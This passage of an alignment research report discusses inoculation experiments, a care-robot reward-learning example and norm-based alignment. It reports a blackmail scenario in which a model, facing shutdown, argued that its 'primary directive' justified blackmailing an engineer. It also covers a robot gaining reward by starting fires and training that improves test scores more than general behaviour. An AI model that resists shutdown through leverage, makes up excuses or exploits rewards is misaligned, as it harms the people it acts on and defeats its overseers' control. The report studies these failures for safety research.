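In the inoculation experiments, the researchers write the prompts and the model cannot create its own permission, so the experiments do not test whether an agent would manufacture an excuse. A language model may only have to write a sentence to create one, whereas the robot in the example has to light a real fire.

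The boxing experiment shows that such a sentence can influence the model that writes it. The model learned to state its policy before answering, and when the researchers inserted that statement, the model became more likely to box the answer. This mechanism doesn't require the sentence to be true. If a model learns that a harmful act is acceptable after a sentence about an emergency, writing that sentence could make the model more likely to carry out the act.

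An example from Kutasov and colleagues is closer to a real excuse. In the blackmail scenario, the model was told to serve American interests. Before blackmailing the engineer, it admitted that this could count as blackmail, but argued that its "primary directive" was to serve those interests and that it could not do so once it was shut down. The goal came from the prompt, but the model produced the argument that the goal permitted blackmail. After training on advice about ethical dilemmas, the model considered the same argument and rejected it, reasoning that a goal does not justify every means. The written argument may not have caused either decision, for the same reasons that a person's explanation may not be what caused their action.

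A request from someone else can also act as permission. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to comply with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

A designer can reduce these risks by giving no credit for circumstances that the agent caused or merely asserted. In the fire example, an independent smoke detector would have to confirm the fire, and the record would have to show that the robot did not start it. This works only if the robot cannot tamper with the detector or the record.

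### Optimising a small mistake

Suppose the robot has learned a weight of only +0.5 for each fire. Starting one fire and breaking the door has a learned return of 8.5, which is less than the 10 for leaving everything alone, so the robot leaves everything alone. A test with one fire would therefore not reveal the error. But if the robot can start five fires, starting them all and breaking the door has a learned return of 10 − 2 + 2.5 = 10.5, so it would do that instead. If the training runs never contained more than one fire, nobody judged a run like this.

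The designer could cap the reward for fires at the amount for one fire, since no rater has seen more. A robot that considers only a few plans might also never find the one with five fires. Either measure would limit the damage without correcting the weight. Neither would help if the error were already large enough to make one fire worthwhile. If the reward accrues for as long as a fire burns, a single long fire could also produce the same result as five. The agent in Armstrong's game similarly exploited a much larger patch of yellow than any rescue had produced.

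The experiments on stated reasons provide only indirect evidence on this condition. Wichers and colleagues report preliminary signs, in two of their four settings, that inoculation becomes less effective with more training steps. They suspect training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. This result concerns the length of imitation training, not an agent's search for high reward, but it suggests that a stated reason may stop protecting a model if training continues long enough.

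Kutasov and colleagues found that more training can also make a test less informative. Increasing their set of training scenarios that resembled the test from about 29 million to 85 million tokens, or word fragments, reduced the rate of unethical choices to about 1%. Yet the model trained on 3 million tokens of ethical advice did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The larger dataset had improved the model's test score more than its general behaviour.

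### Answering to reasons and norms

This report has so far treated reasons as a way to better estimate what a person prefers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. On their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and a ranking records only the resulting preferences. A reward function also puts all values on one scale, although people may have no settled way of trading some of them off. And the standard theory of rational choice covers how an agent should pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

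Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. For other tasks, they propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms. Different systems could then follow different norms. They present this work as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

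Under this proposal, a designer could ask raters whether each run meets an agreed standard instead of which run they prefer, much as raters in the driving experiment judged whether a clip was safe. A rater who enjoys watching doors break could still honestly say that a care robot should not break one in a quiet building. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for treating judgements about a particular norm as if they were overall preferences.

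The objection is that someone must still choose which reasons count. Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree that a robot may break a door only to rescue someone from a fire. Both value a rescue at 10, but the tenant rates the damage to the door at 2 and the landlord rates it at 9. As in the earlier example, the tenant's threshold for acting is a 20% chance of a rescue and the landlord's is 90%. At a 50% chance, the tenant would want the robot to break the door and the landlord would not, even though they agree about the reason.

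Averaging their weights sets the threshold at 55%, so the robot leaves the door alone. If two more tenants with the same view take part, the average falls to 37.5% and the robot breaks the door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject simple averaging and favour agreement, but the outcome of an agreement also depends on its rules. The threshold is the landlord's 90% if the robot may act only when everyone consents, and the tenant's 20% if it must act unless everyone consents to its waiting.

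Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that norms should be determined by an agreement that each of the people affected can accept. This gives a reason to prefer some procedures to others, but it doesn't settle who is affected or what happens if they cannot agree. In the Claude experiments, Anthropic chose the norms itself through its constitution, which determined which explanations the training data contained.

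Norms still have to be interpreted. If a rule allows the robot to break a door in "serious danger", the robot would have to learn what people count as serious from their judgements of particular cases. Those judgements can be inconsistent or self-serving. A landlord who wants to save money on doors may sincerely argue that a 50% chance of rescue is not serious enough.
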